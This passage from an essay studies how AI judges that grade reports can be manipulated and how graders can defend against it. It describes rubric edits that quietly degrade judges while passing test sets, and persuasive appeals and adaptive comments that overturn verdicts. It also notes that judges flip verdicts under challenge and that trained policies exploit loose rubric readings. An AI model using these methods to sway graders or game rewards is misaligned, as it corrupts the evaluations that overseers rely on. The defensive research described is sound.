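The report's author can no longer ask the judge to answer CANNOT_ASSESS on the grounds that nobody defined "adequate", but can still argue about the facts. The author may say that claim 4 is in the standard textbook, and a rival may say that the latest edition qualifies it, but someone can check both statements against the book.

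### Criteria that change once grading starts

Many people who write criteria would say they can't do it properly before seeing submissions, because they find out what they want by looking at them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. It found that developers building AI graders revised their criteria rapidly, and that working through real outputs helped them do so. Teachers do the same, often updating a rubric as they mark to account for common errors. Criteria written for one model's outputs may also need to change when a new model replaces it.

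This objection is serious because an interpretation chosen before seeing the submissions may be a bad one. Our organisers might not realise until the tenth report that authors often put three claims in one sentence, so that nobody can tell which of them the source supports.

But changes made while looking at outputs aren't always improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examines how much of this drift is genuine and how much is overfitting, where people fit their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them. In that study, both domain experts and lay users dropped some themes from their criteria once they began to review outputs, perhaps because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models that write criteria after seeing outputs can similarly anchor on flawed examples. And if one of the examples comes with a persuasive cover letter from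 its author, it is hard to tell whether the judge changed its criteria because it learned something from the example or because the letter persuaded it.

A pilot set deals with much of this. The organisers could grade 40 reports from last year, argue about the results, and change the criterion as often as they like. They would then record the final interpretation and discard the pilot reports, which get no grade under the new scheme. This lets the drafters learn from real examples without benefiting any current author. Researchers keep a model's test questions separate from its training data for much the same reason.

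The pilot has to resemble what the judge will grade. The organisers would learn nothing about undisputed claims from reports with full citations. Who picks the examples also matters, because a party that supplies them can steer the drafters towards the problems it wants solved. If the submissions come from a model in training, the pilot will go out of date as the model's behaviour changes, and the organisers will need fresh samples.

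Interpretations will still drift somewhat. *Who Validates the Validators?* suggests making people reassess earlier outputs after they update the criteria, as teachers do when they regrade. This protects consistency but loses the advantage of choosing the interpretation before seeing the submissions.

### Questions the record leaves open

Eventually the organisers will receive a report they didn't foresee. For example, a contested claim might cite a long AI-generated summary that is available online. The summary meets the record's requirement for a source that readers can find, but the drafters were thinking of articles and books.

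If the judge interprets the criterion for this report alone, the report can again influence the interpretation. The organisers can instead issue a ruling, add it to the record and apply it to every submission, including those the judge has already graded. Courts do something similar under *stare decisis*, the doctrine that they should follow earlier rulings. Courts usually don't reopen closed cases, but a grading scheme can, and regrading 400 reports on one criterion takes little work when the grader is a language model. In training, however, the ruling can only change later rewards, because the policy has already learned from the earlier ones.

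A ruling gives less protection than an interpretation chosen in advance, because the organisers have already seen at least one submission that depends on the answer. They can recover some of that protection by putting the question in general terms to someone who doesn't know which report prompted it, and by checking whose verdicts the ruling would change before they adopt it.

A more philosophical objection is that a locked text still needs interpreting. The organisers replaced "adequate" with "contested", defined "contested" by reference to "standard" works, and could go on to define "standard". As Hart saw, this process never quite ends, but it is still worthwhile because "Does a standard textbook state this?" leaves much less to argue about than "Is this adequate?" The organisers can measure the difference by giving both versions to several judges, under several interpretive instructions,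 and comparing how much disagreement each version produces.

The same wording can also produce different verdicts when the judge is set up differently. The judges that Liao and colleagues tested were more lenient when they received all 57 rules together than when they received them one at a time. Whoever fixes the interpretation should therefore also fix the model version, the full prompt, the order of the criteria and the settings.

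Prediction markets would be a natural place to fix the interpretation in advance. Traders buy contracts that pay out if a described event happens, so both sides stand to gain or lose money depending on how someone reads the description. If the operator named an AI judge and published its prompt when it listed the contract, traders could test the judge on hypothetical events before they bought. One drawback is that a contract may outlast its judge, since companies withdraw models, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro. Another is that a trader could keep testing the judge until they found wording for an announcement that would sway its verdict. Hong and colleagues raise the same worry about any transparent, standardised grader.

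### Lobbying the drafters

If the organisers fix the reading in advance, an interested party has every reason to lobby them instead of the judge.

A change made at this stage can be very hard to notice. In Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, the researchers edited rubrics so that a judge did as well as before on a standard test set but worse on other material. The judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers counted how often they agreed with human labels. This table gives the results for the most damaging edit, to a rubric about harmlessness:

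| Judge | Test set: original rubric | Test set: edited rubric | Other material: original rubric | Other material: edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.7% | 68.2% | 82.2% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 54.3% |

A quality check on the test set would have shown an improvement for all three judges. On the other material, two of them did only slightly better than chance after the edit. The edit was designed for Qwen3-14B but had a similar effect on the other two judges. In the three other pairs of datasets, the edited rubrics lowered Qwen3-14B's agreement by much less, between 4.6 and 9.5 points.

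Reading the rubric carefully might not have helped either, because both human and AI evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. Models trained on verdicts from the edited rubrics also lost to those trained on verdicts from the originals in about 60% of comparisons on the other material. In one example, the edited rubric favoured brevity, and the trained model gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better.

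Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards. For the harmlessness rubric in the table, showing the judge correctly labelled examples reduced the 27.9-point loss to 25.3, and a majority vote of three judges reduced it to 25.7. Requiring the rubric to pass a second test set made no difference there, but it cut the losses on the other three pairs to between 2.5 and 4.8 points.

These results bear on the first premise of the argument for deciding early. Ding and colleagues measured the damage on items not used in the editing, and a small sample of the same kind of material was enough to design the edits. An interested party can therefore shape an interpretation to favour one kind of submission before any real submissions exist, and the recorded date will still look proper.

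The drop would have been obvious, however, to anyone with human labels for the material the judge was going to grade. This is another reason to draw the pilot set from real use. Labels are less decisive when a criterion is ambiguous, because they depend on how the labellers read it. The organisers can still grade the pilot reports under the old and the proposed wording, list every verdict that changes, and check what those reports have in common. If most of them come from the party that proposed the change, the organisers should at least hear from its competitors before they lock the text.

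Fixing the interpretation therefore makes drafting matter more, because a bad edit does more harm once it is locked in. But a drafting dispute happens only once, and it can happen in public with opposing interests present. A student or a small publisher is more likely to find an ally there than in a private exchange between one author and the judge.

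## Hearing arguments about a grade without rewarding persuasion

Even when the organisers have recorded a reading of a criterion, they sometimes need to hear from an author, because the judge may have missed a source or the record may not cover the case. Refusing every objection would leave all of the judge's mistakes in place, but if the organisers forward every objection to the judge, some authors will argue their way to a pass.

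Tests of a safeguard should therefore measure both how often the judge keeps a right verdict after hearing a bad argument and how often it corrects a wrong verdict after hearing a good one. A judge that never changed a verdict would score perfectly on the first measure without correcting any mistakes.

### Telling the judge to be careful

The easiest safeguard is to add a sentence to the prompt. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. On competition mathematics problems, this reduced the effect of appeals to pity and to the judge's earlier verdicts, but not of appeals to the author's effort or to the judge's role as a fair evaluator. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible to persuasion, because it repeated the persuasive language in its reasoning. The test was small, with one judge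 and one set of problems. Without a warning, each appeal had raised scores on that set by less than 2%, so the warning had little inflation to remove.

Cai and colleagues ran a larger test on JUPE, their benchmark of answers about images. Ten judges graded answers that came with persuasive explanations, and the researchers added one of five sentences to the instructions. These are the average results:

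| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation shown, nothing added | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Be conservative about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

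The two warnings raised the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by only about one percentage point. The conservative instruction raised it by 6 points, but most of that gain came from two small models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B, which gained 22 and 23 points. The other eight judges gained about 2 points on average.

With the instruction, both Gemma models also rejected about 15 percentage points more of the right answers. For the 12B model, signal detection theory gives a d' of 0.64 with and without the instruction, so the judge got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its threshold c rose from −0.97 to −0.36, which means it became stricter.

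Having the judge solve the problem first gave a smaller average gain, but it helped Gemini 3 Flash more. That model rejected 37.4% of wrong answers, up from 30.8%, and hardly any more right answers. This method depends on the judge being able to find the answer. A judge can't work out the correct meaning of "adequate" in the same way, but it could write down its interpretation before reading the author's letter.

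An advocate can also adapt to a warning given to the judge. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, studied models that return only a probability, an option or a score. Outside comments that added no facts overturned about a third of the correct decisions of one such model, Jev. The most effective comments proposed another reading of the criterion. The researchers then told Jev that the comments were unverified opinions and must not change its answer. The warning blocked 41 of 75 sets of comments that had worked before. But when the attacking program could write new comments against the warned model, it succeeded in 14 of 59 cases, compared with 20 without the warning.

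### Grading without the author's commentary

In JUPE, leaving out the explanation had a far larger effect than any added sentence. The judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers instead of 24.4%, but they also rejected twice as many right ones, an increase of about 11 per 100 right answers. If both errors matter equally, leaving out explanations reduces total errors only when more than about two in five answers are wrong.

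Wang and colleagues propose a procedure called the Provenance Gate, which allows comments but limits their effect. The model decides the case first without any comments, then with all of them, and finally with only entries from authorised sources, such as a designated reviewer. Only the third decision counts. If outsiders' comments alone caused a change, the software holds the change and reports it.

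The third request also asks the model whether any authorised entry changes or reinterprets the criterion. If the decision has changed and the model doesn't give a clear enough "no", the case goes to a person. The procedure adds at most one request to those the application already makes. Outsiders' text never enters the request that settles the decision, so better writing can't help them. Wang and colleagues prove this assuming that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that the software labels every source correctly. The gate blocked every attack they replayed.

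However, the gate holds back even comments that point out a real error. If our author gave the page number for a missed source, it would have no effect until an authorised reviewer passed it on. The gate also does not cover persuasive sentences inside the report itself.

Another problem is that Wang and colleagues treat the rule as fixed when they define manipulation, so any change that an outside comment causes without adding a fact counts as manipulation. That is fair when a criterion has only one reasonable meaning, but our author may have a sound argument about "adequate" that contains no new fact. The organisers could still use the comparison to list the reports whose verdicts depend on a letter, and have a person read those letters.

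### Separating facts from meaning

An appeal form could require the author to name the disputed point and quote the passage in the report that settles it. Software can check that the quotation is genuine, and the judge then needs to read only that passage. This works well when the judge has overlooked a source, and it leaves no room for pleas about hard work. But a genuine quotation may not support the author's claim, and quoting the report can't settle a dispute over what a word like "adequate" means in the grading criteria.

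In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) suggest a related rule that would require a judge to identify a substantive error before changing a verdict. They have not tested it.

When a dispute is about what a criterion means, the organisers could divide the work between two judges. The first would receive the criterion, its purpose and an argument for each reading, but not the report or its author's name, so it couldn't favour a particular author. It would write a ruling, and the second judge would apply that ruling to the report without seeing the arguments, so they couldn't sway the grade directly.

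This arrangement has weaknesses too. The first judge might still prefer the better-written argument, and whoever phrases the question can slant it. The question may also leave out the detail that makes the case difficult. Hwang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues, and Dutta and Moharir did not test splitting the work between two judges, so the support for it here comes from reasoning. An experiment could give the same appeals to a single judge and to a pair who split the work, and count how often polishing an argument changes the verdict.

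### A new judge for the appeal

The judge that gave a grade may be a poor choice to hear the appeal. Dutta and Moharir had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Only 2 of the 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the request, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judge to reconsider. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed. Of the changes they could check against human preferences, 64% were for the worse.

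In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judges' first verdicts. The judges then changed 19% of their verdicts, moving away from the answer argued for about as often as towards it. The judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to the argument itself.

The closest evidence on starting afresh is the comparison by Kim and Khashabi, in which models received the same rebuttal in two settings:

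| Setting | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Objection in the same conversation | 45% | 66% |
| Both answers side by side in a new session | 31% | 56% |

The new session corrected fewer wrong answers but kept more right ones, so its overall effect on accuracy was better. At these rates, if only 20 of 100 appealed verdicts were wrong, the new session would correct about 11 of them and overturn about 25 of the 80 right ones. Hearing appeals this way improves accuracy only if more than about 36% of the appealed verdicts are wrong.

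These figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the "new judge" was the same model without the earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini did worse in the new session, so the organisers should test the model they plan to use.

Authors rarely appeal against a pass. Even with a new judge, appeals therefore mostly correct mistakes that hurt authors and leave undeserved passes in place. The organisers can find undeserved passes by regrading a random sample of the reports that passed.

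### Which verdicts to send to people

People can't recheck every grade, so the organisers need a way to pick out the verdicts most likely to change under pressure. *Jagged Judges* compared three predictors, all measured before anyone challenged a verdict. The best was the size of the majority among nine judges. Verdicts with larger majorities flipped less often, with a correlation that averaged 0.59 in magnitude. The figure was 0.42 for how consistently a judge answered when asked repeatedly, and 0.37 for whether its verdict stayed the same when two arguments were swapped.

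Larger majorities were associated with fewer flips in all 84 combinations of task, scale and pressure. The correlation was almost zero in one combination, though, which was the five-point version of the task on hedged answers with a model adapting its arguments to the judge.

Dutta and Moharir found a similar pattern with two judges. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on pairs where the judges had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed. The judges' stated confidence did not help identify the weak verdicts, because it never fell below 70 out of 100.

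The 43% shows that agreement is far from a guarantee. If several judges make the same mistake, a large majority will also keep the item away from the people who might notice the error. Asking nine judges costs about nine times as much as asking one. Organisers with only one judge can ask it the same question several times instead, but the signal is weaker.

When judges disagree over an ambiguous criterion, people may not need to regrade every item. Suppose nine judges split on 60 of 400 reports, mostly over claims too new to appear in a textbook. The organisers can decide once how to treat such claims and have the judges apply that decision. They should decide without seeing the authors' names or letters, because jargon and repetition can sway people too.

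### Training a judge to accept good arguments

Training could make a judge more resistant to persuasion, but what it learns to resist depends on the examples. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to name the persuasion tactic in an argument and keep the correct answer. In one training example, someone argues from the history of a basketball team. The reply labels this strategic repetition and restates the answer without saying what is wrong with the history. A judge trained only on such examples might also name a tactic and restate its grade when an author points to a source it missed.

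In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. Two small models discussed trivia questions, and software tried several replies at each turn to see where each would lead. A reply earned points for giving the right answer and for every right answer that followed from it. Training favoured the higher-scoring reply, whether it resisted or accepted persuasion, and used a balanced mix of both kinds.

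The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B on conversations in which half the arguments were misleading and half were correct:

| Training | Right answer despite a misleading argument | Right answer after a correct argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

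Training models only to resist persuasion almost eliminated their ability to accept corrections. It also failed to protect their right answers, probably because some of the trained models began refusing to answer. Training that balanced resistance and acceptance improved both results.

This is encouraging for appeals about facts, but it is unclear how well the method would work for arguments about meaning, because it needs questions with known answers to score the replies. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that, after balanced training, a smaller model's decision to switch answers depended almost entirely on the probability it already assigned to each answer, and very little on how confident the other speaker sounded. That works for trivia if the more plausible answer is usually right. In a dispute over what "adequate evidence" means, the same habit might lead a judge to keep its initial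 reading.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used moral dilemmas from classic novels and rewarded a model for arguments that it rated highly itself. The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but sycophancy and reframed questions remained problems.

### Reading an unclear term against its drafter

When a contract term has two reasonable readings, courts sometimes choose the one that is worse for the party that wrote it. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*, and policyholders often rely on it against insurers. The rationale is that the drafter could have written more clearly, while the other side usually had to take the wording as it was. Many courts use the rule only after other ways of finding the meaning have failed.

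The rule is useful when the drafter has a stake in the grade. Suppose a company writes the criteria for a benchmark and enters its own model. If a criterion is unclear, the organisers can choose the reading that helps the company least and apply it to every entrant, which gives the company a reason to write clearly. The organisers can treat a trade association that lobbied for vague wording the same way.

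An exam board, by contrast, gains nothing when a candidate fails. Reading its criteria against it would mean favouring the candidate in every doubtful case, which lowers the standard and rewards skill at finding ambiguities. If places are limited, each candidate who benefits may displace another who didn't write the criterion either. Reading rules against whoever wrote them also gives no clear answer in content moderation, where the platform wrote the rules but the poster and the complainant want opposite readings.

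The rule would backfire in training. The developer writes the rubric, so the judge would resolve every doubt in favour of the policy and reward the loose readings that policies already learn to exploit. It would be safer to leave an unclear criterion out of the reward until someone clarifies it.

### Treating like cases alike

Applying a ruling to every report is fair to authors who didn't appeal and gives everyone less reason to lobby. In a ranking, an author gains little from a lenient reading if it raises rivals' scores by the same amount.

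But if a fluent letter persuades the organisers to adopt a bad reading of the criteria, applying it consistently will spread the mistake to 400 reports instead of one.

An advocate can also misuse the principle. In the tests by Hwang and colleagues, appeals to the judge's earlier verdicts raised the average score in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set. When they worked, they had the largest average effect of the seven kinds of appeal. The judge had no record of past verdicts to check the claim against. Precedents and the reasons for each decision should therefore come from the organisers' files, not from an author's description.

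### One appeal from start to finish

Under the reading that our organisers recorded in March, a main claim needs no source if a standard reference work states it without qualification. Suppose the judge fails our author's report because it finds neither claim 4 nor claim 5 in a standard work. The author appeals on three grounds:

- Claim 4 is on page 212 of the standard textbook.
- Claim 5 is too recent for the textbook, but the field's professional association has published it in a consensus statement, which should count as a reference work.
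- The report took eight months, and two senior colleagues admired it.

A staff member sets aside the third ground because it concerns neither a fact about the evidence nor the meaning of the criterion. A new judge then receives claim 4 and page 212, without the letter or the earlier verdict. It confirms that the textbook states the claim without qualification, so claim 4 needs no source. This corrects a mistake without changing the recorded reading of the criterion.

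Claim 5 raises a question that the record doesn't cover. The staff member phrases it generally, asking whether a consensus statement from a professional association counts as a standard reference work. Nine judges see the question and the record, but no report, and split 5–4. The organisers then decide it themselves, after considering one short argument for each side.

They go back to the reason they recorded in March, which was that readers should be able to check what they might reasonably doubt. They provisionally decide that a consensus statement counts if the association published it before the deadline and anyone can obtain it.

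Next, the organisers look for other reports that the ruling would affect. The judge listed every main claim and its source when it graded, so the software can find the 61 reports, out of 400, that failed because a contested claim had no source. The new judge regrades all 61 under the provisional ruling, again without seeing any letters. Our author's report and 21 others now pass. The 22 reports come from 19 authors, and the organisers find no sign that the ruling favours one group.

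The organisers adopt the ruling, publish it with their reason, and change all 22 grades. Our author's score rises from 7 to 10 out of 10, and the other 21 reports also gain the 3 points for evidence, although none of their authors appealed. If the organisers had rejected the consensus statement, claim 4 would still have been corrected, but the report would have stayed at 7 because of claim 5.

This ruling can only raise grades, because it lets more claims go without a source. A stricter ruling could take a pass away from authors who had followed the published record. The organisers should save stricter rulings for the next round, when authors can read them before they submit.
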